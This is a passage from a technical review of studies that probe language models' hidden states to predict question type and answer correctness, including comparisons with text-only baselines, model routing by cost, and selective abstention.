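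A text-only baseline would show how well the wording alone predicts the label. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), which tested probes for harmful requests, classifiers based on word counts were 84–100% accurate, close to the probes' own accuracy. An overall average can also hide categories where a probe does no better than the baseline. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that identify the operations in a model's written reasoning beat text-only classifiers overall, but not at detecting where the model breaks a problem into parts, because stock phrases reveal that step. For matched pairs, the baselines should include sentence embeddings, which can capture how the opening sentence and the question fit together.

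Finally, the researchers should test the probe on a dataset from another source that contains both recall and reasoning questions. They should also score the pairs along random directions, choosing the best layer the same way as for the probe. Noël found that a direction with no information about testing still reproduced a large part of the published scores, because the two groups of prompts differed so much on the surface.

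A useful test would compare two probes on the pairs, one trained on ordinary benchmarks and one on other matched pairs.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The benchmark-trained probe is near 50%, but the pair-trained probe does well | The benchmark-trained probe relied on source or wording. The hidden states may still contain a type signal, subject to the checks below. |
| Both probes are near 50% | A simple probe can't extract the type at this token and layer. It might still be available elsewhere in the model. |
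| The text-only baseline or random directions do as well as the pair-trained probe | The result is no evidence of a type signal beyond the wording. The pairs may need closer matching. |
| The pair-trained probe beats these controls but fails on the new dataset or with new templates | The probe learned something specific to how the researchers wrote or presented the pairs. |
| The pair-trained probe beats the controls on the pairs, on the new dataset and with new templates | The hidden states probably contain information about what a question demands. |

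Steering would then test whether the model uses that information. The researchers could push hidden states along the probe's direction and, with equal strength, along 199 random directions, which would allow a p-value as low as 0.005. If only the probe's direction helped with one type of question and hurt the other, the model probably uses the information. If random directions had the same effect, the question type might be readable from the hidden states without affecting the answer. An operator could still use such a probe to choose between running a search and retrying the reasoning, because that choice requires only an accurate prediction.

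## Predicting whether the answer will be right

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly is trained on the model's answers, marked right or wrong, so researchers don't have to decide what counts as recall or reasoning. Several groups have built such probes since 2025. Their results agree fairly well on factual questions but seem to conflict on mathematics.

### A direction learned from trivia

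In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of subtraction as Hong and colleagues, but with right and wrong answers in place of the two question types. They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a layer and computed the direction using TriviaQA, then applied that direction unchanged to five other datasets. The questions in three of these ask for a single fact: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, or which country won a particular Olympic gold medal. The other two datasets are a set of simple sums and the GSM8K word problems.

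They compared the direction with each model's stated confidence, a percentage they asked for before the model answered. They also trained a text-only baseline on the same trivia results, using an OpenAI model's embedding of each question and no hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models, and the last column compares the direction with the better alternative for each model.

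| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text-only baseline | Stated confidence | Direction's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | −0.06 to +0.07 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | +0.06 to +0.12 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | +0.07 to +0.22 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | −0.04 to +0.11 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | −0.08 to +0.35 |
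| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | −0.10 to +0.02 |

On trivia itself, the text-only baseline beat the direction for five of the six models, probably because it had learned which trivia topics are hard. That helped less on cities and birth years, where the direction did better for every model. On medals, the direction was only slightly better, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was worse.

The direction performed robustly when built from only 160 trivia questions, and it did as well with 2,560 as with all 48,540. An operator could therefore build such a direction from a small set of checked answers.

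However, a direction can rank the questions in a new dataset well even when its original threshold doesn't work there. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.84. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used the trivia threshold to separate "right" from "wrong", accuracy on the city questions was 50.0%, no better than guessing. A direction and threshold computed from city questions reached 77.4%. An operator who moves a probe to new questions would need some checked answers from the new set to reset the threshold.

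More flexible probes may do better on factual questions. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on the hidden states of the question's tokens in *DRIFT*. On TriviaQA, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.76 for the trivia direction on the same model. They reached 0.83 on Natural Questions, 0.84 on WebQuestions (questions about people, places and things) and 0.82 on MMLU-Pro, which mixes recall with reasoning. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each dataset. When they fixed the layer and tested each probe on datasets not used to train it, most AUROCs were still between 0.72 and 0.88.

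### Unprompted "I don't know" answers

Some of the models sometimes replied "I don't know", even though the prompts asked for an answer in a set format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that these questions scored at the low end of the trivia direction, below questions the model answered incorrectly. The direction may therefore track something like confidence.

The extreme cases for Mistral 7B fit this reading. Among the birth years it got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had the highest scores. Its wrong answer of 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, also had a high score.

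Part of the pattern arises because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction. These replies also make the probe look more useful than it is, because an operator gains little from a warning about a question the model would have declined anyway. A warning about a confident error, like the one about Milne's birth year, is much more useful.

### Simple sums and word problems

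The trivia direction worked surprisingly well on arithmetic. But the problems ranged from 5 + 2 to products like 531 × 955, so they differed obviously in difficulty, as they did in Kadavath and colleagues' test of P(IK). The text-only baseline was weak here because it had been trained only on trivia, and counting the digits would have been a fairer comparison. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, asking the model for its confidence worked better than using the direction (0.91 against 0.84).

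The trivia direction predicted success on GSM8K about as well as guessing, and computing it from more trivia questions didn't help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and mathematical success may lie along different directions. A direction they computed from GSM8K itself classified held-out problems with 65–67% accuracy, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. These accuracies must give right and wrong answers equal weight, because Mistral 7B got only 10.7% of the problems right, and always predicting failure would otherwise have scored 89%.

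The three worked examples in the GSM8K prompt gave only a final number, and the models evidently copied this format. They solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, solves 69% when it can write out its working. The probe was therefore predicting whether a model could solve a multi-step problem without writing out the steps, which is not how people normally use models for mathematics.

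### Probes trained on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, let models write out their working and trained probes on results from the same kind of question they wanted to predict. Their main probes were linear, meaning they used a weighted sum. For each dataset, they used validation questions to choose which layer and which of the last few prompt tokens to probe.

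On mathematics, a model succeeded if the most common of its five answers was right. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it succeeded if any of five programs worked. Two text-only baselines used the question's word frequencies and length. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Test questions | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
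| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | LiveCodeBench | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | LiveCodeBench | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

A probe can predict success on reasoning questions, including GSM8K. The wording of code problems already contained most of the signal. Wording was much less predictive on GSM8K, where the probe had a larger advantage over using the wording alone.

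Even within mathematics, a probe often did worse on a dataset it had not been trained on. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, close to the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K itself. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.52 and 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between mathematics, code and factual questions.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) found a weaker signal in another study of mathematics, *Knowing Before Saying*, which used algebra questions (AQuA), Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12) and olympiad problems. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they selected problems so that each model got half of them right with step-by-step reasoning. They then trained a small neural network on 10,000 hidden states from the end of the prompt and tested it on 1,000 others. As a text-only baseline, they used BERT, an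 older and smaller language model, on the same prompts.

| Problems | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: BERT | Mistral-7B: probe | Mistral-7B: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Cn-k12 | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |

The probe was more accurate every time, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 points, and each accuracy is uncertain by about three points. Afzal and colleagues compared layers by their accuracy on the test set, which favours the probe. They also limited each solution to 512 tokens, and Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402. Some of the "failures" may be solutions that were cut off, so the probe and BERT may partly be predicting length.

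Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained their probe on whole answers but needed only the question when they used it. The probe gives each point in an answer a value *V*, an estimate of how good the finished answer will be. At the last token, training moves *V* towards the checked result. At every earlier token *t*, training moves it towards the value one token later:

V(t) → γ · V(t + 1)

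Here γ is a discount factor. If *V* is 0.5 at one token and 0.8 at the next, and γ is 1, training raises the 0.5 a little. Over many answers, these updates carry information about the result back to the end of the question, where the probe can make a prediction before the model writes anything.

A question counted as easy if the model answered it correctly three times out of three, and hard otherwise. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, the AUROC was 0.94 on MMBench (multiple-choice questions about images) and 0.93 on ScienceQA (school science). It fell to 0.86 on MathVista, which combines mathematics with images, 0.81 on CommonsenseQA, 0.73 on StrategyQA and 0.67 on GSM8K. A second model, InternVL3-8B, showed a similar pattern. On GSM8K, asking Qwen how difficult the problem was gave an AUROC of 0.50.

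The high scores are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues did not train a simple text classifier on the same labels. MMBench covers many different skills, and a probe could do well by picking out questions that test skills the model lacks. The probe transferred well from ScienceQA to MMBench (0.89) but less well from StrategyQA to CommonsenseQA (0.66). A probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B was no better than guessing on Llama-3.1-8B, so each model needs its own probe.

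### Prediction when the model reasons for longer

Users can set GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and the model writes more thinking tokens at higher settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the linear probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A non-linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, raised the average AUROC at high effort to 0.76. They conclude that the signal is still present at high effort but is harder for a linear probe to extract.

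The results for each dataset suggest something less dramatic.

| Probe and effort | MATH (5,000 questions) | GSM8K (1,319) | AIME 2025 (30) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, low | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Linear, medium | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Linear, high | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Non-linear, high | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Most of the linear probe's fall and all of the non-linear probe's recovery come from AIME 2025. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B got 28 of its 30 problems right, so each probe's AUROC there depends on how it ranked the two wrong answers. Without AIME, the linear probe's average still falls, but only from 0.81 to 0.77, and the non-linear probe does worse, at 0.72.

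There is still some evidence of a decline. The AUROC fell on GSM8K, but the stronger evidence is its fall from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a series of school contests. It didn't fall on MATH.

The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on the results of students who took the contests. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict both these ratings and the share of attempts on which the model succeeded. For GPT-OSS-20B, the predicted and actual student ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.84 at every effort level. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was 0.58 at low effort and 0.40 at high effort. Part of that drop may occur because the model made only five attempts per problem. As it improves, more problems tie at five out of five, which leaves fewer differences to rank.

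The model also wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Long reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of failure. The probe predicted failures better than the student ratings did at all three effort levels, which suggests that it detects more than general difficulty. This comparison doesn't show whether an outside model could predict the failures equally well.

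### Choosing a model for each question

If a probe can predict failure, an operator can send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the three effort levels of GPT-OSS-20B. Each of the five options has its own probe, which estimates the probability *p* that the option will answer correctly. The router picks the option with the highest value of:

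p − λc

Here *c* is the option's typical cost, scaled from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight the operator gives to cost. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model has a cost of 0, and an expensive one has a cost of 1. If their chances of success are 85% and 95%, the cheap model scores higher, 0.85 to 0.75. If the chances are 40% and 90%, the expensive model scores higher, 0.70 to 0.40.

The table gives the results on MATH, with costs from a commercial provider's prices.

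| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every question | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, for every question | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, for every question | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.9% | $15.43 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Router with perfect predictions | 95.7% | $6.37 |

In the headline result, the router roughly matched GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for up to 70% less. High effort is wasteful on this dataset, though, because using medium effort for every question also costs about 70% less and loses only 0.6 points. Compared with medium effort, the router with λ = 0.2 gained 0.3 points and cost 12% less.

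The result for λ = 0 is better evidence that the probes help. The router chose the option most likely to succeed, regardless of cost. It was more accurate than using any one option for every question, and it cost 29% less than always using high effort. It still fell far short of a router with perfect predictions, so better probes could save much more.

On AIME 2025, the router matched the accuracy of high effort at over a third less cost, though on only 30 problems. It gave no benefit on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5% right for $0.43 and the router cost $0.47 to reach the same accuracy.

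### Why the trivia direction fails on word problems

The studies of facts and mathematics are compatible. Success on reasoning questions can be partly predicted before the model answers, but the direction that predicts success on trivia mostly doesn't predict it on word problems. It is less clear why the direction doesn't transfer, because the studies differed in several ways at once.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues propose that a model may represent its chance of answering correctly along different directions for facts and for derivations. The direction computed from GSM8K was more accurate, which supports this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also supports it. The paper trained probes on hidden states from written reasoning in 25 tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes transferred moderately well among logical, temporal, spatial, causal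 and linguistic tasks (AUROCs of 0.62–0.75), but less well between these tasks and arithmetic (0.55–0.63).

But the difference between recall and reasoning doesn't fully explain where a direction works. The trivia direction also predicted success on sums. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, apart from those for cities and birth years, even though most of these datasets test facts. Many success directions may therefore be specific to one dataset. The trivia direction may rely on something more general because trivia covers so many topics.

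Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute their better results to supervised training, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used labelled right and wrong answers to find the trivia direction. The more important differences are probably that Lugoloobi's group trained on mathematics, chose the layer for each dataset and let the models write out their working. When Moreno Cencerrado's group chose the best layer for GSM8K after seeing the results, the trivia direction's AUROC rose to between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the model. Neither group compared the same model on the same word problems with and without written working, so their results don't show how much that difference matters.

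The outcome of a derivation may also be undecided when the question ends. In the train fare example, the model may set the problem up correctly and only later use the full fare for the children. A probe at the end of the question can only estimate how likely that mistake is, because it hasn't happened yet.

Even if a probe gave a model's exact chance of success on every question, its AUROC would be limited by how much those chances varied. If the chance were 95% for half the questions and 75% for the rest, the AUROC would be only 0.70, because many failures would be on questions the model usually gets right. If the chances were 99% and 10%, the AUROC would be 0.95. Factual questions may be closer to the second case, since a model has often either stored a fact or not. This limit could also help explain why probes do better on MATH, whose problems vary widely in difficulty, than on GSM8K,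 whose problems are more alike.

The models in that test, however, answered the word problems without writing out any steps, so unsettled outcomes explain little of the trivia direction's failure. They better explain why probes remain imperfect when models write out their steps.

Two experiments that interrupted models support the idea that the answer develops as the model writes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen2.5 models after each step of their working on GSM8K, asked for the final answer, and found that the models worked towards it step by step. Afzal and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 problems from each of their collections. Halfway through its solution, Llama gave the same answer as it did at the end on 40% of AQuA problems, 42% of Cn-k12 problems and 28% of olympiad problems. The interruption itself caused some of the differences between halfway and final answers,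 since the olympiad figure was only 57% even with 99% of the solution written.

Yet on the olympiad problems, the probe was as accurate before the first token (76.4%) as after the complete solution (75.9%). If the model usually didn't have the answer early on, the probe was probably detecting how hard the problem was for the model. But on AQuA, the probe's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 69.4% for Llama and from 64.7% to 80.2% for Mistral, so the written solution did give it new information.

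Whether a model will recall a fact isn't always determined by the end of the question either. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking can help a model recall facts that it fails to recall immediately. A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly without thinking may therefore be wrong about the same model when thinking is on.

### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, separated difficulty from what happens during reasoning by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times on every token. In each logic puzzle, it had to judge from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. It answered each puzzle four times, with some randomness.

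The probe used hidden states up to the 48th token of the model's reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated a conclusion. Because these tokens come after the question, this isn't a success prediction in the strict sense. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it had written. But a predictor using only the number of rule applications a puzzle needs and the length of the prompt reached 0.686.

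Kirin therefore ran a second test on 1,164 harder puzzles, with a stronger baseline that combined the token probabilities with six features of the puzzle. This baseline scored 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states alone (0.683). Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its score to 0.734, but the increase might be due to chance. The baseline was hard to beat because one of its features was the correct option, which an operator wouldn't know.

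Comparing answers to the same puzzle rules out differences in difficulty. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. Both answers follow the same prompt, so their hidden states are identical until the model starts writing, and a probe at the end of the question could do no better than 50% on these pairs. The difference the probe detected therefore emerged in the first 48 tokens of the answer.

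A classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the 48 tokens did just as well on these pairs, at 75%, so much of that information was also visible in the text. The probe seems mainly to have detected wrong answers that reached their conclusion quickly. Across all 237 pairs in the second test, it chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise. On GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time, the probe chose correctly in only 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

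Kirin also tested the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Adding it to the question features raised the AUROC by 0.026 on the harder puzzles and 0.012 on GSM8K training problems, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. The hidden state before the first token held little information about success beyond the question's difficulty, at least for this small model.

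## Testing whether the signal is about the model or about the question

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without detecting anything specific to that model. Most models will get a minor botanist's birth year wrong, so a probe that has learned to recognise obscure people will correctly predict the failure. To test whether the signal is specific to model A, researchers train two probes to predict whether A will answer correctly. One uses A's hidden states, and the other uses those of a second model, B, that has read the same questions.

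If the two probes do equally well, an outside model could have made the same prediction. If the probe on A's states does better, A may have privileged knowledge, meaning that its hidden states contain information about its own success that an outside model's do not. But if B is a weak model, its probe may do worse because B represents the questions poorly. This test is less relevant to predicting a question's type, which depends mostly on the question.

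### What a small outside model can predict

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used only the output of a small, separate sentence encoder to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer questions correctly. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, so it can represent what a question is about but stores few facts. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, and 0.67–0.70 on five other datasets.

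The encoder could use several clues. One is the topic, because Llama was much better at some topics than others. Another is whether the question offers two choices, which makes it easier because a guess is right half the time. Faulty answer keys also leave a pattern. For example, if a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks other correct answers wrong, and the probe learns that such questions are "hard".

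Removing these clues lowered the scores. When Seo and colleagues took the two-choice questions out of HotpotQA, the AUROC of a probe on Llama's own hidden states fell from 0.81 to 0.73. The encoder's fell further, from 0.68 or 0.70 (the published tables give both figures) to 0.55, so the probe's lead grew from 10–12 points to 18. On ParaRel, its lead grew from 6 points to 13 when the test topics were absent from the training data. These results show that scores on ordinary benchmarks overstate how much a probe detects about the model, though it may still detect something.

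The remaining lead may not come from privileged knowledge either. Llama stores far more information than the encoder, so it can detect that a name is obscure, and another large model could do the same.

The probes' lead over text-only baselines also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four baselines that used features of the question. On samples of PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21–25 percentage points more accurate. Its lead was 5.7 times that of the Qwen3-1.7B probe on one dataset and 2.2 times on the other. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the results for Qwen3-4B were within two points of those for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened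 the signal.

### Large models predicting each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) compared models of similar size in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 MMLU questions to predict whether a named model would answer correctly, then tested them on about 3,500 other questions.

In one version, the predictor could see the answer. Qwen then predicted Llama's success with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. This comparison favours the model that knows more about the subject, because it can check the answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second version that hid the answer, with these AUROCs:

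| Whose success | Qwen2.5-72B predicting | Llama3-70B predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted its own success better than Llama predicted Qwen's, by 0.031, but it also predicted Llama's success better than Llama did, by 0.006. Averaging the two models' advantages at predicting themselves (0.031 for Qwen and −0.006 for Llama) cancels out the effect of one model being a better predictor overall, and leaves an advantage of about 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.01 or less for two pairs of smaller models, and differences this small could easily be noise.

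Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are not very informative, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

They also trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models. Without seeing any answers, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model's results. Evidently, other models' successes and failures help predict a given model's. However, MMLU mixes recall with reasoning, so an advantage limited to factual questions could be hard to see in these results.

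### Wrong answers that look like recall

Even a signal from a model's own memory may not show whether its answer is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can help a model answer questions about his career, but it can also lead the model to give his birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu.

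Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it came from something the model had stored about the subject. They called the other errors "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

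Cheang and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the prompt. For Llama, the probes separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They used one group, associated errors, for those that relied on the subject as heavily as right answers did, so these were likely to be harder to tell from right answers. An operator still needs to catch these errors, and they are more common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of prompts produced an associated error, compared with 1% among those with the fewest.

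Cheang and colleagues didn't test for privileged knowledge, because they didn't try to predict one model's errors from another's hidden states. Whether a model is recalling something could be information available only from inside that model. But much of the signal for unassociated errors was available from outside it, since page views alone separated those errors from Llama's right answers with an AUROC of 0.87.

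*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found a related problem in probes on completed answers. When the model misjudged whether its answer was correct, the probes often matched the model's judgement.

### How agreement hides a private signal

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons on ordinary questions can miss privileged knowledge because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K). They classed HotpotQA as factual because the models had to answer without its supporting documents.

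On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. To see why this matters, suppose models A and B answer ten questions and have the same result on eight. Two probes predict whether A will be right:

| Question | A's answer | B's answer | Prediction from A's states | Prediction from B's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
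| 5 | Right | Right | **Wrong** | Right |
| 6–7 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong | **Right** | Wrong |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Right | **Wrong** |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | **Right** |

The predictions in bold are mistakes. Each probe makes two, so both are 80% accurate, and both have an AUROC of 0.79. But the probe on B's states has only predicted B's own results, which usually match A's. On questions 9 and 10, where the models' results differ, only the probe on A's states is right.

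The actual results on the full test sets resembled the totals in this example. A model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage in predicting its success on either facts or mathematics. Gemma's states predicted its own success on factual questions slightly better than other models' states did, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of Qwen's and Llama's success, so Gemma may just represent questions better.

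Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, where A succeeds whenever B fails, because a probe could then learn to predict A's success by inverting B's signal.

On the factual questions, the probe on a model's own states now beat the best outside probe for all three models on all three datasets. On average, it closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. For example, raising AUROC from 0.500 to 0.525 closes 5% of the gap to 1.

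On mathematics, a model's own states gave no advantage, even on questions where the models disagreed. The evidence from MATH is more reliable because it had 2,519–2,967 such questions for each pair of models, while GSM1K had only 142–216. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe predicted failures in mathematics better than student ratings did. That is compatible with this result, because problems that are unusually hard for one language model may be hard for others too.

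Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model can retrieve. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, appeared about 25–40% of the way through the model and then grew, which fits gradual retrieval from memory. Mathematics may also involve little private information, since the outcome of a long calculation may still be undecided when the question ends.

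Familiar names account for much of the factual signal. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes on the model's own states kept 54–75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K, the same change reduced the AUROC to 0.49, no better than guessing. The factual result resembles the feeling of knowing in people, which also depended on familiarity.

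### How strong the evidence is

The advantage on disagreements is real but small. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-32B as another outside source. The three smaller models' own states still had an AUROC advantage of 0.015–0.034, averaged over layers, although two of the three advantages on Mintaka were no longer statistically significant. At the best layers, the advantage was 0.030–0.081. Qwen3-32B's own states had an advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka. This is the only check on a model larger than 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is unknown.

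The probes also predicted poorly on these questions. The published gains imply that probes on a smaller model's own states had an average AUROC of only about 0.50–0.57 on factual disagreements. Some of their lead over outside probes comes from the outside probes doing worse than chance. In the ten-question example, the probe on B's states fails because it predicts B's results rather than A's. Such failures still suggest that B's states contain information specific to B, but they exaggerate how much A's states would help on ordinary questions.

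A shift in the data could also explain the result. Questions on which models disagree tend to be harder, and a probe of a model's own states might do better on hard questions for reasons unrelated to privileged knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that greater difficulty should weaken both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. Difficulty alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but their argument isn't conclusive, because selecting questions on which models disagree hurts any outside probe that tracks its own model's results.

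Researchers could also train one probe on B's hidden states and another on A's and B's together, then compare the two probes on ordinary questions. Any improvement from including A's states would show how much they add to the information in B's. This comparison wouldn't require selecting questions by their results.

### When an outside predictor is enough

For mathematics, an outside predictor did as well as the model's own states in these tests. It may also be enough for an ordinary mix of factual questions, where the AUROC from the three smaller models' own states differed from that of the best outside source by −0.012 to +0.021. An outside predictor is the only choice when a company doesn't give access to a model's hidden states. One predictor can work for several models, but it needs a record of which questions each model got right.

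Such a record can be more useful than self-knowledge in related tasks. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used their own past results to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. When another model made the predictions from the same results, the correlation was 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same examples.

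Reading a model's internal states is most worthwhile when the operator already runs the model and the questions are factual. It then adds almost no computation, whereas an outside predictor requires a second model. Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B suggest testing each model separately, since the signal may be much stronger in some than in others.

Privileged knowledge should matter most when an operator has to choose between two similar models for each factual question. The choice affects accuracy only when one model would be right and the other wrong. A model's own states have an advantage on these questions, but their AUROCs are about 0.50–0.57, so they would improve the choice only slightly.

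## Deciding when to abstain

A success prediction can be useful even if it is often wrong, because a system can use it to decline the questions it is least likely to answer correctly. Researchers call this selective prediction. The system scores how likely its answer to each question is to be right, answers if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains, for example by replying "I don't know". Its coverage is the share of questions it answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) call the error rate among those answers the selective risk.

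### Trading coverage for accuracy

Suppose a model is given 50 recall questions, of which it would get 60% right, and 50 reasoning questions, of which it would get 90% right. If it answers them all, it makes 20 errors on the recall questions and 5 on the reasoning questions. Now suppose 20 of the recall questions score below the threshold, and the model would have got 15 of them wrong. Declining those 20 leaves 10 errors in 80 answers, or 12.5%, but also loses 5 correct answers. The table compares this with cruder policies, using average results for those that choose at random.

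| Policy | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Decline 20 questions at random | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Decline 20 recall questions at random | 80 | 17 | 21.3% |
| Decline the 20 recall questions below the threshold | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
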